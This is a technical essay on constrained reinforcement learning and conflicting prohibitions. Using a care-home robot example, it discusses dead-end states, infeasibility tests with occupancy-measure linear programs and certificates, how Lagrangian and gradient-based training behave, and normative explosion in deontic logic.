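Moving objects, like clocks, can cause an agent that stands still to break a prohibition. If a group forbids being within a metre of a moving bed, a robot standing in a hospital corridor complies only until a porter wheels a bed past. Parthasarathi and Fraichard (2007), in *An Inevitable Collision State-Checker for a Car-Like Vehicle*, point out that a moving object can hit a vehicle that has already stopped. Instead of braking, they propose matching the object's velocity, because two objects that keep the same velocity never collide unless they are already touching. Braking is the special case in which the object is stationary. The robot could move ahead of the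 bed at the porter's pace, if it can go that fast. But if beds approach from both ends of the corridor, keeping pace with one brings the robot into the other.

Finally, the agent may start in violation. Suppose a group forbids the robot to be in the medicine store, and a technician switches the robot on inside it. The prohibition covers every state-action pair with that state, so driving out violates it too. No policy is permitted, although leaving at once is plainly better than staying all day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes a similar dispute about people whose own wrongdoing has left them with conflicting requirements. Some philosophers accept that such people may have no right option. Others, such as Thomas Hill, hold that morality must include guidance on how to act well from now on, however people got into their situation. Instructions for someone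 who has already broken a rule are known as *contrary-to-duty imperatives*, and a set of forbidden pairs contains none. Counting violations would favour leaving the store, because leaving at once takes one forbidden step and staying all day takes many.

### Dead ends over time

Whether the prohibitions are infeasible depends on where the agent is. The philosopher Ruth Marcus, quoted in the encyclopedia's entry, calls a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. The rules of groups A, B and C are consistent by this definition, because nobody brings a tray to a door in a home where every resident eats in the dining room. Their consistency does not help a robot already at the door, but it suggests that the robot should not have gone there.

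Scobee and Sastry's procedure for states where every action is forbidden determines how early the robot has to turn back. Suppose the robot starts in the kitchen, where it may wait or enter the lift. Once in the lift, it can get out only at the ward, into a corridor that is too narrow to turn round in and leads to the resident's door. One group forbids waiting in the lift because other people need it, and another forbids waiting in the corridor because it blocks the trolleys. At the door, the groups' combined prohibitions cover all five actions.

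| Pass | State with no action left | Action that the procedure strikes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Door | Going forward along the corridor |
| 2 | Corridor | Leaving the lift |
| 3 | Lift | Entering the lift from the kitchen |
| 4 | No new state | None |

Waiting is the only action still permitted in the kitchen, so the prohibitions paralyse a robot that starts there. The same prohibitions are infeasible for a robot that starts in the lift.

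The procedure must stop, because a finite model has finitely many state-action pairs and every pass except the last removes at least one. When it stops, the agent can choose an action in any state that still has one and reach a state that also has one, so it can continue forever without a violation. A violation is unavoidable from a state with no actions left, because each action there is either forbidden by some group or leads to a state that ran out of actions on an earlier pass.

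A robot that checks only whether its next action is permitted would enter the lift. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a state *initially feasible* if some policy satisfies the controller's constraint over the period it looks ahead. They call a state *endlessly feasible* if it and every state that follows are initially feasible, whichever of the constraint-satisfying policies the controller chooses at each step. Their example is a car that must keep a positive distance from the car ahead at the next time step only. At high speed, it can meet this requirement for a while, until braking can no longer prevent a collision.

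The kitchen is initially feasible under the original prohibitions but not endlessly feasible, because one of its permitted actions leads to the door. Once the procedure has struck out the lift, the kitchen is endlessly feasible. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that tightening a controller's constraint preserves or enlarges the region where the controller stays feasible indefinitely, as long as the constraint is no stricter than the real requirement over all future steps.

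#### Uncertain outcomes

When an action's outcome is uncertain, Scobee and Sastry write, the meaning of an empty state is less obvious, and they propose one treatment in an appendix. They assume that whoever supplied the demonstrations selected ones that satisfy the constraints, so no recording shows anyone ending up in an empty state. If action $a$ in state $s$ leads to an empty state with probability $p$, its outcomes in the recordings will appear to have the probabilities

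$$P^C(s'\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s' \text{ is empty,}\\[2pt] \dfrac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{1-p} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the staff can reach the dining room by a safe route or by a shortcut that leads to a dead end one time in ten. In the recordings, the shortcut will always succeed. It will also look slightly less popular than it is, appearing in 47% of the recordings if staff choose each route equally often.

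The adjustment corrects for this selection when a program infers constraints, but it would mislead a robot planning its own route, because the robot would treat the short cut as risk-free. Scobee and Sastry state that the adjusted probabilities describe apparent behaviour and not the real system.

For planning, the robot needs the real probabilities and a different rule. If a permitted policy must have no chance of a violation, the procedure must strike out every action that could lead to an empty state, then repeat as before. This rule can be far too strict. Suppose every move has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sliding the robot into a forbidden state, and a passer-by might push it there while it waits. The procedure then strikes out every action, and the robot's position is technically infeasible, although it could make ten moves with a 99% chance of violating nothing. A violation budget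 above zero avoids this problem.

### Prohibitions that are harmless one at a time

Suppose the corridor ends at a junction where the robot must turn left or right, because a line of trolleys behind it prevents it from stopping. Group A forbids turning left and group B forbids turning right, so the robot can obey either group but not both.

Let $U(F)$ be the set of states from which no policy can be sure of avoiding a violation of $F$. If the agent cannot avoid violating group A's prohibition, it cannot avoid violating the union, and the same is true of group B. It follows that

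$$U(F_A)\cup U(F_B)\subseteq U(F_A\cup F_B).$$

The two sides can differ, since the junction belongs to the right-hand side but not the left. A state belongs to the left only if every policy risks violating the same group's prohibition, whereas on the right every policy must risk violating some group's prohibition, but the group can differ from policy to policy.

Roboticists have studied the same structure with obstacles in place of groups. An inevitable collision state, a concept introduced in *Inevitable collision states*, is one from which the robot eventually hits something whatever it does. Write $D_i(\pi)$ for the states from which policy $\pi$ leads to a collision with obstacle $i$. The formula that Parthasarathi and Fraichard use for inevitable collision is, in this notation,

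$$\bigcap_{\pi}\bigcup_i D_i(\pi).$$

Checking each obstacle separately and uniting the results gives $\bigcup_i\bigcap_{\pi}D_i(\pi)$, which can be smaller than the full set of states where collision is inevitable, because a car might be able to swerve round either of two obstacles but not both. Althoff, Brand and colleagues note that programs therefore had to recompute the whole set whenever a new object appeared, and they propose a modified calculation that can add objects one at a time (*Computing unions of inevitable collision states and increasing safety to unexpected obstacles*, 2011).

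The order of operations matters in the same way for prohibitions. If a program runs the dead-end procedure on A's list and B's list separately, it strikes out nothing, because each list leaves an exit from the junction. Combining the lists afterwards still leaves the corridor open, and the robot enters the trap. The program has to combine the lists before it runs the procedure. It has to repeat both steps whenever it adds a group, because the new group may forbid the last exit. At a junction with ten exits, nine groups that each forbid a different exit leave one open, and a tenth group can forbid that one.

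Continuous controls produce the same conflict without any junction. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) defines constraints as compatible at a state if a single control input satisfies all of them there. If group A wants the robot to move at at least 0.5 metres per second to avoid holding people up, and group B wants it to stay below 0.3, either constraint can be satisfied alone, but no speed satisfies both. *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* (2023) makes this point about controllers that choose each input by solving an optimisation problem. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) gives conditions under which several constraints remain jointly feasible for some systems, but notes that a controller can still encounter points where its problem has no solution.

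Separate checks are enough when the groups restrict independent choices. If A restricts only where the robot drives, B restricts only how loudly it speaks, and the robot can set its route and volume independently, then it can combine any route that satisfies A with any volume that satisfies B. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) proves a related result for systems made of several parts. For certain sets of states, the separate calculations combine exactly if the parts share no controls. If they share controls, the input that suits one part may not suit another.

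The difficulty also disappears if the robot only has to satisfy one group at a time. *SafeSpace* (2026) relies on the fact that if a system can remain forever in each of several regions, it can remain forever in their union. At the junction the robot can always pick a group it is able to obey and keep obeying it. The same is not guaranteed for the overlap of the regions, where the robot must stay to obey every group.

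### Learned prohibitions that already include dead ends

So far the dead ends have come from prohibitions that the groups hold. A learned prohibition may also include the demonstrators' own dead ends. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that constraint inference recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, and not just the failures themselves. Control engineers call this larger set a *backward reachable tube*. In the paper's example, someone driving through a forest wants to avoid hitting trees. A car that is close to a tree and moving fast towards it will hit it whatever the driver does, so a careful driver avoids that situation too. Recordings of the driver show neither situation, so they can't be used to tell the two apart.

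The proof starts from a lemma. An expert who maximises some measure of performance while avoiding the failures has exactly the same optimal policies as one who avoids the whole tube, since entering the tube means failing later. The main theorem concerns a learner that first trains a policy with no constraint, then fits a classifier to separate the states that this policy visits from those the expert visits. The best classifier scores each state by

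$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\text{how often the learner visits } s}{\text{how often the expert visits } s},$$

which is infinite where the learner goes and the expert never does. The theorem assumes a perfect solver and a form of training that rewards randomness. As a result, the learner visits every state and the expert visits every state outside the tube. The states with an infinite score are then exactly the tube.

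The classifier forbids every state the expert never enters, and it recovers the tube only because this expert enters every state outside it. With real staff, the learned set would contain the tube and also any place they had no reason to go. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is difficult to guarantee in practice, and they show that recordings of many tasks can together provide it. The lemma also needs an expert who plans for the worst case. The tube includes states in which only a gust of wind would cause a crash, and a less cautious driver might pass through them on a calm day.

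In the experiment, a simulated car must get from a start to a goal without touching a round obstacle. An agile version can change its speed and direction by up to 1.5 units, and a less agile one by up to 0.7. Qadri and colleagues trained simulated experts that knew where the obstacle was, collected about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals, and applied the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues to these demonstrations. They also computed each car's true tube numerically. The less agile car has the larger tube, and the learned constraints resembled the computed tubes for both cars. This comparison is mainly visual, because the classification scores, according to their caption, compare the learned set with the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to gaps in the experts' coverage.

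This affects a robot that learns from several groups, because its body differs from theirs. Suppose group A's heavy trolleys take two metres to stop at walking pace, and group B's light ones take half a metre. Neither group wants anything to fall down the stairs. From A's recordings the robot learns never to head for the stairs at walking pace from within two metres, and from B's it learns the same rule for half a metre. The union of these prohibitions enforces the stopping distance of the heaviest trolley, although the robot could stop in ten centimetres. If a resident's door is one metre before the stairs and the robot can move only at walking pace, the resident gets no meal.

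Qadri and colleagues reason about such transfers but do not test them experimentally. They conclude that a constraint learned from a less agile system makes a more agile one overcautious, and note that the transferred constraint may leave no feasible policy. Running the dead-end procedure on a learned constraint can make both problems worse, because it adds the robot's own margin to the demonstrators'. For future work, they suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics and forbidding only the intersection, the states that every learned constraint forbids. A cautious robot learning from several groups would do the opposite and avoid every state that any group forbids. Taking the intersection works for the stairs because both groups are avoiding the same thing, but like pooling the recordings, it discards any objection that only one group holds.

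Even perfectly learned tubes would not include the trap at the junction. Group A's staff pass through the junction by turning right and group B's by turning left, so both sets of recordings show people passing safely. The robot has to find such traps itself, using its own dynamics, after combining the lists.

### An infeasible state and an infeasible policy

A robot can keep violating prohibitions even when they don't conflict. Yang and colleagues call a *state* infeasible if no policy satisfies the constraint from it, and a *policy* infeasible in a state if that policy fails to satisfy the constraint there. Under the prohibitions of groups A and C, the door is a feasible state because the robot can knock, but a policy of waiting is infeasible there. Under the prohibitions of all three groups, every policy is infeasible at the door, so the state itself is infeasible.

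The two problems need different remedies. In a simulated emergency-braking task, Yang and colleagues trained a policy by reinforcement learning. After 50 training steps, the policy started in a state that met the constraint but later violated it, while after 10,000 steps its whole trajectory complied. Relaxing the constraint after 50 steps would have weakened a rule the vehicle could keep. They also show a controller that plans only five steps ahead and brakes too late, which calls for a longer horizon or a better constraint. More training or planning will not help the robot at the door when the three groups' prohibitions together rule out every action it can take.

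Infeasibility and paralysis are easy to confuse because nobody can try every policy. Parthasarathi and Fraichard test a limited set of evasive manoeuvres and label a state as doomed if all of them fail. This is cautious, but if the set is too small, they may label most states as doomed. Similarly, if a program in a care home tries three ways of delivering a meal and finds all of them forbidden, another way may still be permitted.

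The same caution applies to paralysis. An agent penalized heavily for violations during training may learn to stand still even when a permitted and useful policy exists. The reward it earns is therefore only a lower limit on the highest reward the prohibitions allow.

### Measuring paralysis

A natural measure of paralysis is the share of the unconstrained gain that the best permitted policy can still achieve:

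$$\rho(F)=\frac{V_F-V_0}{V^*-V_0}.$$

The value of $\rho$ is 1 if the prohibitions do not lower the value the agent can achieve, and 0 if the best permitted policy is only as good as doing nothing. If the null action is forbidden, $\rho$ can be negative, because every permitted policy may be worse than doing nothing. If no policy is permitted, $V_F$ does not exist, so it is best to report infeasibility separately. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves $\rho$ unchanged. In the example of the resident's door, $\rho$ gives these results.

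| Groups obeyed | Best permitted action | Reward | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Enter silently | 2 | 100% |
| A | Knock or call | 1 | 50% |
| B | Enter silently | 2 | 100% |
| C | Enter silently | 2 | 100% |
| A and B | Wait | 0 | 0% |
| A and C | Knock or call | 1 | 50% |
| B and C | Enter silently | 2 | 100% |
| A, B and C | None | – | Infeasible |

How much a group's prohibitions reduce the robot's reward depends on which other groups it obeys. Obeying group A alone halves the reward and obeying group B alone doesn't reduce it, but obeying both eliminates it. A designer who measured each group separately would expect A and B together to leave 50%.

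The measure depends on the reward and on how finely it separates tasks. Suppose the robot's shift consists of one meal worth 2 and eight laundry rounds worth 1 each, and no group objects to the laundry rounds. Under A and B the robot can still earn 8 out of 10, so $\rho$ is 80%. Under all three groups, $\rho$ is also 80% if the robot starts away from the door, because it can do the laundry without going near the resident. Both values are high even though the robot never delivers the meal. Calculating $\rho$ for each task separately and reporting the lowest value reveals the problem.

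Discounting can also mislead in the other direction, by making a short delay look like near-paralysis. With a discount factor of 0.9, a permitted detour that delivers the same meal ten steps later gives a $\rho$ of about 35%, even though the delay is the only harm. If the delay does not matter, a designer can set the factor to 1 for this calculation.

Removing one group at a time shows which prohibitions are responsible. When all three groups are in force at the door, dropping A brings $\rho$ to 100% and dropping B brings it to 50%. Dropping C makes the problem feasible again, but $\rho$ is 0%. A program that only looks for a way to satisfy the remaining constraints treats dropping C as no worse than dropping A or B. If it drops C, the robot complies with A and B by waiting outside the door, so the resident does not eat.

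## Testing whether any policy satisfies every group

A designer can check five actions at one door by eye, but can't check every policy for a whole shift that way. A care home with 50 locations and five actions at each has about $10^{35}$ ways to choose one action per location, before counting policies that randomise. If the model is finite and the designer knows how actions change the state, a *linear program* can test exactly whether any policy satisfies every group. A linear program is a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, and standard software can solve one with many thousands of unknowns.

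### Counting visits instead of choosing actions

The test is difficult because violations don't depend linearly on a policy's probabilities. Suppose the robot leaves the kitchen with probability $x$ and, once at the door, knocks with probability $y$. It then knocks in a fraction $xy$ of shifts. The robot never knocks if $x=1$ and $y=0$, or if $x=0$ and $y=1$, but under the policy halfway between these two, $x=y=\tfrac12$, it knocks in a quarter of shifts.

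The *occupancy measure* avoids this problem. It describes a policy by the expected number of times the robot performs each action in each state, with later times discounted:

$$d(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big].$$

These numbers have to fit together, because the robot must arrive in a state before it can act there. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, then for every state

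$$\sum_a d(s,a)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

The left-hand side counts visits to $s$, and the right-hand side counts starts there plus arrivals from elsewhere. Any nonnegative numbers that satisfy these equations belong to some policy. Dividing $d(s,a)$ by the total for its state gives the probability of choosing $a$ there. Group $i$'s budget becomes

$$\sum_{s,a}c_i(s,a)\,d(s,a)\le\epsilon_i .$$

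The constraints are now all linear in $d$, so a policy within every budget exists exactly when this system has a solution. For the 50-location home, the system has 250 unknowns and 50 equations, and each group adds one inequality.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, use the same rewriting for problems with continuous states and actions. Their proof needs the set of occupancy measures to be convex, meaning that the average of two policies' measures is also some policy's measure. A robot can produce that average by tossing a coin at the start of the shift to choose which policy to follow until the end. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write out the version for episodes with a fixed number of steps. They note that convexity depends on allowing randomised policies and leave deterministic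 policies to future work.

### Budgets at the resident's door

For a single decision at the door, the occupancy measure is just the probability of each action. Let $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ be the probabilities that the robot violates the prohibitions of groups A, B and C. As before, $p_A+p_B+p_C=1$, because each action violates exactly one of the three. A policy that meets all three budgets therefore needs

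$$\epsilon_A+\epsilon_B+\epsilon_C\ge 1 .$$

Budgets that add up to at least 1 are also enough for a policy to satisfy every group, because the designer can split 1 into three parts, none larger than its budget, and assign each part to an action that violates the corresponding group's prohibition.

| Budgets for A, B and C | Sum | Best permitted mixture | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9 | None | – |
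| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.2 | 40% silent entry, 40% knocking, 20% waiting | 1.2 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.0 | Half silent entry, half knocking | 1.5 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.0 | Always wait | 0 |

With budgets of 0.4, any fixed choice of action violates one group's prohibition every time, so the robot can comply only by randomising. The last row passes the test even though the resident never eats. To detect this paralysis as well, the designer can use the same linear program to maximise the reward. The result, $V_F$, is the highest reward that any compliant policy can achieve.

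### A proof that no policy exists

Software that reports "no solution" might have a bug, and the groups affected may want a reason they can check. When each budget is 0.3, they can add $p_A\le0.3$, $p_B\le0.3$ and $p_C\le0.3$. Since $p_A+p_B+p_C=1$, this gives $1\le0.9$, which is false, so no policy satisfies every group.

This sum is an *infeasibility certificate*. In general, a certificate is a list of nonnegative weights $y_i$, one per group, such that

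$$\min_\pi\sum_i y_i J_i(\pi)>\sum_i y_i\epsilon_i ,$$

where $J_i(\pi)$ is the expected violation of group $i$'s prohibition under policy $\pi$. A compliant policy would have a weighted total no larger than the right-hand side, so no such policy exists. At the door, the weights are 1, 1 and 1. Farkas's lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities, guarantees that every infeasible linear program has a certificate. Checking one is easier than the original problem, because the left-hand side is an ordinary planning problem with a single cost and no constraints.

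The proof does not need a group with weight zero. Removing unneeded groups one at a time, until every remaining group is needed, leaves an *irreducible infeasible subset*. No policy can satisfy all the groups in this subset, but if any one of them is left out, some policy satisfies the rest. Groups A, B and C form such a subset when each has a budget of 0.3.

Suppose a fourth group, D, consists of evening volunteers who also object to waiting and have a budget of 0.3. The designer can find an irreducible subset by trying to remove each group in turn and rerunning the test.

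| Group removed | Groups left | Does a policy exist? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | Yes | Put A back |
| B | A, C, D | Yes | Put B back |
| C | A, B, D | No | Leave C out |
| D | A, B | Yes | Put D back |

The procedure ends with A, B and D. If it had tried removing D before C, it would have ended with A, B and C, which is also irreducible. A designer who saw only the second result might drop group C and find the problem still infeasible because A, B and D conflict. Dropping A or B would resolve both conflicts, but whether to drop a group or choose larger budgets instead is a separate question.

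Testing the groups in pairs would miss all of this, because every pair leaves the robot at least one action, even with budgets of zero. Larger subsets can also be infeasible even though removing any one group would make them feasible. For one decision among five actions, such an irreducible subset can contain up to five groups, for instance when each group forbids a different action outright. A designer with twenty groups could check all 190 pairs and all 1,140 triples without finding this conflict. Solving one linear program with all twenty groups detects it without checking the 15,504 sets of five.

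### What training does when nobody has run the test

Many learning programs never solve this linear program. They use *Lagrangian training*, which gives each constraint a multiplier $\lambda_i$ and trains the policy to maximise

$$V(\pi)-\sum_i\lambda_i\big(J_i(\pi)-\epsilon_i\big).$$

After each update of the policy, the program raises the multipliers of constraints that are over budget and lowers the others, but never below zero:

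$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_i+\eta\,(J_i(\pi)-\epsilon_i)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. When a compliant policy exists, the penalties can grow until the policy respects the budgets and then settle. At the door with budgets of 0.3, they never settle. Whatever the robot does, the three changes add up to $\eta(1-0.9)$, and stopping a multiplier at zero can only make the total larger. The sum of the multipliers therefore grows by at least $0.1\eta$ at every update.

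An idealised learner that finds the best policy for the current multipliers at each update would go through three phases. The table assumes all multipliers start at zero and the step size is 0.01.

| Updates | Behaviour | Average change in the multipliers per update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to about 140 | Silent entry | A rises by 0.007 |
| About 140 to 640 | Alternates between silent entry and knocking | A and B each rise by 0.002 |
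| From about 640 on | Alternates between silent entry, knocking and waiting | A, B and C each rise by 0.00033 |

In the last phase, the robot violates each group's prohibition a third of the time on average, slightly more than the budget allows. The split is equal because the step sizes are equal. Doubling group A's step size would change the shares to 32% for A and 34% for each of the others, so whose prohibition the robot violates most would depend on a technical setting. The policy at any single update is also less balanced than the average. If an engineer stops training and installs the latest policy, then at every delivery the robot will perform whichever action the last update favoured.

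Rising multipliers are a sign that no policy can comply with every prohibition, but they don't prove it, because they also rise while a policy is still learning to comply. Paternain and colleagues' analysis gives a firmer test. For any multipliers, the maximum of the Lagrangian is an upper bound on the reward of every compliant policy, so if it drops below the lowest reward any policy could earn, no compliant policy exists. In the door example, the bound drops below zero only after about 28,000 updates. The designer can get an answer sooner by using each multiplier's growth between two points in the last phase as a weight in a certificate. The three multipliers grow equally in that phase, so the weights are equal and the proof is the sum that gave $1\le0.9$.

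### Guarantees that assume a margin

The usual assumption that keeps multipliers bounded is the *Slater condition*. It requires a policy that stays below every budget with some room to spare. Formally, there must be a policy $\pi$ and a margin $m>0$ with

$$J_i(\pi)\le\epsilon_i-m\quad\text{for every } i .$$

With three equal budgets of $b$, the largest possible margin at the door is $b-\tfrac13$. It is about 0.067 for budgets of 0.4 and negative for budgets of 0.3.

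Feasibility alone is a weaker requirement. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses "Slater's condition" to mean that some policy stays within every budget, and states that this keeps the multipliers bounded. The door is a counterexample when the budgets add up to exactly 1. A compliant policy exists, but adding the same number to all three multipliers leaves the Lagrangian unchanged, so optimal multipliers can be arbitrarily large.

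The Slater condition fails for every outright prohibition, because a robot cannot violate a rule fewer than zero times and so no policy can stay below a violation budget of zero. It fails even for groups A and C, who both accept knocking. A designer can restore it for those two groups by giving each a budget of 0.01, which gives knocking a margin of 0.01. No change that small restores it for all three groups together.

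Paternain and colleagues assume the Slater condition for their main theorem, which shows that the best bound from the multipliers equals the best reward of a compliant policy. Li, Shu and colleagues also assume it to prove some of the strongest recent guarantees. Their algorithm learns to balance several rewards, and with high probability every policy it tries during training stays within all the budgets. The basic version must be given a strictly safe policy and its costs in advance. When a new policy might exceed a budget, the algorithm follows the safe policy with some probability, chosen so that the expected cost of the mixture stays within the budget. Nobody could supply such a safe policy in the door example with budgets of 0.3.

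A second version searches for the safe policy itself. One learner tries to reduce violations, while an opposing learner puts more weight on whichever constraints the policy is breaking. The search stops once the accumulated evidence of a margin passes a threshold. The number of episodes needed to guarantee success grows with $1/m^2$, where $m$ is the margin. Lowering the three budgets at the door from 0.4 to 0.34 shrinks the margin tenfold, so the search may need a hundred times as many episodes. With budgets of 0.3, the evidence never reaches the threshold. The search can therefore confirm that a safe policy exists, but a long search without success doesn't show that none exists, because it could happen with budgets of either 0.34 or 0.3.

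### Opposed gradients and true infeasibility

A learner whose policy is a neural network improves it by making small changes to the network's parameters. The *gradient* of $J_i$ is the change that increases violations of constraint $i$ fastest. Yao and colleagues call two constraints conflicting at the current policy if their gradients point in sufficiently opposite directions, so that reducing one violation tends to increase the other. In their example, a car's lane-keeping constraint conflicts with its minimum speed constraint at one moment, although drivers routinely satisfy both. They say such conflicts are not inherently a problem, but find that they can cause training to get stuck.

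Gradients can't be used to tell whether a compliant policy exists. At the door, $p_A+p_B+p_C$ is always 1, so the three gradients add up to zero and at least two of them oppose each other. The gradients don't depend on the budgets, so they are the same for budgets of 0.3, which no policy meets, and budgets of 0.4, which many policies meet. Infeasibility can also occur when no gradients oppose each other. If one group wants the robot's motor below 40 decibels and another wants it below 35, both gradients point toward a quieter robot. But if the motor makes 45 decibels at its slowest speed, no policy satisfies either group.

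Yao and colleagues' method, GradS, deals with the training difficulty. Before each update, it shuffles the constraints and checks them one by one, skipping any whose gradient is nearly parallel or strongly opposed to one it has already kept. It then uses one of the kept gradients, chosen at random, for the update. In one test, a simulated car earns reward for following a circle and incurs costs for crossing a boundary, driving too fast and driving too slowly. The table averages the results over four standard learning algorithms.

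| Treatment of the constraints | Reward | Worst violation, as a multiple of its budget |
|---|---|---|
| Use all gradients equally | 22 | 2.94 |
| Use only the most violated constraint | 5 | 2.73 |
| Pick one constraint at random | 213 | 1.44 |
| GradS | 197 | 0.72 |

GradS kept average costs within every budget with three of the four algorithms, but exceeded one budget by 18% with the fourth. The three successes show that the car's constraints were compatible and that ordinary training had failed to find a compliant policy. At the resident's door, no policy satisfies every constraint, so GradS could not find one. The multipliers would still grow without end, because the lower bound on their growth holds for any policy the method produces.

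CoMOGA, the method of Kim, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, addresses conflicts among several rewards and treats safety constraints separately. It looks for the smallest parameter change that improves every reward by a required amount and keeps every cost within budget, according to a linear approximation. If the current policy is already over budget, it drops the rewards for that update and looks for the smallest change $\Delta\theta$ that satisfies

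$$J_i(\theta)+\nabla J_i(\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta\le\epsilon_i\quad\text{for every } i .$$

CoMOGA satisfied all the constraints on balance, height and foot timing in tests on simulated walking robots. An alternative that combined a different conflict-avoiding method with Lagrangian training violated one of them on the four-legged robot.

At the door with budgets of 0.3, this recovery step has no solution. The gradients sum to zero, so adding the three inequalities cancels them and again leaves the contradiction $1\le0.9$. Kim, Hong and colleagues specify that the parameter change is zero when the calculation has no solution, so with exact gradients the policy would not change. An engineer who saw the parameters stop moving could easily mistake this for successful training. Estimated gradients would not cancel exactly, so the policy might instead drift in a direction set by the estimation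 errors.

A third design combines all the constraints into one measure of risk. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) give each state a score between 0 and 1 that rises with the size of the violations there, and train a network to predict how these scores will accumulate. Their method resolves conflicts between reward and risk. When the direction that improves the reward opposes the one that reduces the risk, it removes the opposing part of each and combines what is left. They prove that, with exact gradients and a small enough step, the update improves both.

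In simulated emergency braking, the method stopped the car in time from all 15 starting states and came within 1.05% of the optimal cost on average. On four navigation benchmarks, it violated constraints in 0.3% to 4.9% of episodes, compared with 3.3% to 48.5% for a standard Lagrangian method.

Hao and colleagues guarantee that the risk approaches the lowest level that any policy under consideration can reach, which need not be zero. Under a union of prohibitions, if the violations at the door are equally severe, all five actions have the same risk in a single delivery, so every policy is already at the lowest level. The risk gradient is then zero, so the method follows the reward alone. The robot would learn to enter silently every time, violating only group A's prohibition, and would still formally meet the guarantee.

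### When the dynamics are unknown

Without a known model, it is easier to show that a compliant policy exists than to show that none does. The designer can train a policy by any method and measure its violations in fresh trials. Suppose that, elsewhere in the home, a policy violates each of three groups' prohibitions in 25% of test deliveries, and each group's budget is 30%. About 820 deliveries are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the policy meets all three budgets. No number of trials can confirm that a policy meets a budget of zero, but 300 deliveries without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%.

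When a finite model's probabilities and costs are unknown, a designer can also conclude that no policy meets every budget. At each stage of their algorithm, Li, Shu and colleagues construct the set of transition probabilities consistent with the data and use the lowest plausible estimate of each cost. With high probability, every policy that meets the budgets also passes this optimistic test, so if no policy passes, the designer can infer that no compliant policy exists. Li, Shu and colleagues don't use the test this way because they assume that a compliant policy exists. If no policy passes, their algorithm falls back on the known safe policy.

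Showing that no policy satisfies every group takes data that somebody may not want the robot to collect. For example, the robot may be able to observe objections at the door without knowing in advance which actions cause them. If it tries each of the five actions 44 times and meets an objection every time, the designer can be 95% confident that every action violates some prohibition more than 90% of the time. The three groups' violation rates then add up to more than 0.9 under any policy, so they can't all stay within budgets of 0.3 each. Collecting this evidence takes 220 deliveries, each of which violates somebody's prohibition.

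When prohibitions are learned as neural networks, the designer can do an exact check only in limited cases. For example, if the robot has five actions in its starting state, the designer can run every group's network on all five. If every action is forbidden by at least one network, no policy satisfies the outright prohibitions. This check needs no knowledge of the dynamics, but it can't find dead ends further along the route.

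Over longer periods, the designer can choose weights for the groups and train a policy solely to minimise the weighted violations. If the best policy found still exceeds the weighted budgets, this is evidence of infeasibility but not a certificate, because training may have stopped too early, as it had after 50 steps in Yang and colleagues' braking task. Training for longer and from different starting points strengthens the evidence, as does running the same training on a problem of similar size that the designer knows to be solvable.

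The limited precision of the policy network also matters. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network matches a given policy's action probabilities to within $\varepsilon$ in every state, the absolute differences between their occupancy measures, each scaled to add up to 1, sum to at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ over all state-action pairs. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is 0.1. The discounted share of time in violation could then differ by up to half of that, or 5 percentage points, because an excess on some pairs is balanced by an equal shortfall on others. A policy that complies by a smaller margin than this might exist even though no network of that precision complies.

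These tests apply to the prohibitions the robot has inferred, which may include false ones. The designer can use an irreducible infeasible subset to decide which groups' recordings to check first.

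## Conflicts between norms and rules for deciding which gives way

If no policy satisfies every group, at least one group's prohibition has to give way. Logicians have studied how to decide which one for decades, and so have researchers on *multi-agent systems*, in which several independent programs or robots interact. They mostly deal with written rules, which they call *norms*. Norms include obligations, prohibitions and permissions.

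In *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas* (2013), the logician Lou Goble defines a *norm conflict* as a situation in which an agent ought to do several things and could do any one of them, but cannot do them all. Calinescu and colleagues examined a conflict between two emergency-call rules, and the three groups' prohibitions at the resident's door form a three-way conflict.

### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

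$O(x)$ means "it ought to be that $x$". Let $a$ mean that the robot neither enters silently nor leaves the tray, $b$ that it neither knocks nor calls, and $c$ that it does not wait. Let $y$ be any statement, such as "the robot blocks the fire exit". Goble's argument runs as follows.

1. The three groups' prohibitions give $O(a)$, $O(b)$ and $O(c)$.
2. The robot must perform one of its five actions, so $a$, $b$ and $c$ cannot all be true.
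3. If an agent ought to do each of several things, it ought to do them all together. This principle is *aggregation*, and it gives $O(a\wedge b\wedge c)$.
4. In classical logic, something impossible necessitates everything, because there is no possible case in which it happens and $y$ does not. So $a\wedge b\wedge c$ necessitates $y$.
5. If an agent ought to do one thing, it ought to do whatever that thing necessitates. This principle is *inheritance*, and it gives $O(y)$.

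The robot therefore ought to block the fire exit. The same steps show that it ought to keep the exit clear. This result is called *normative explosion*.

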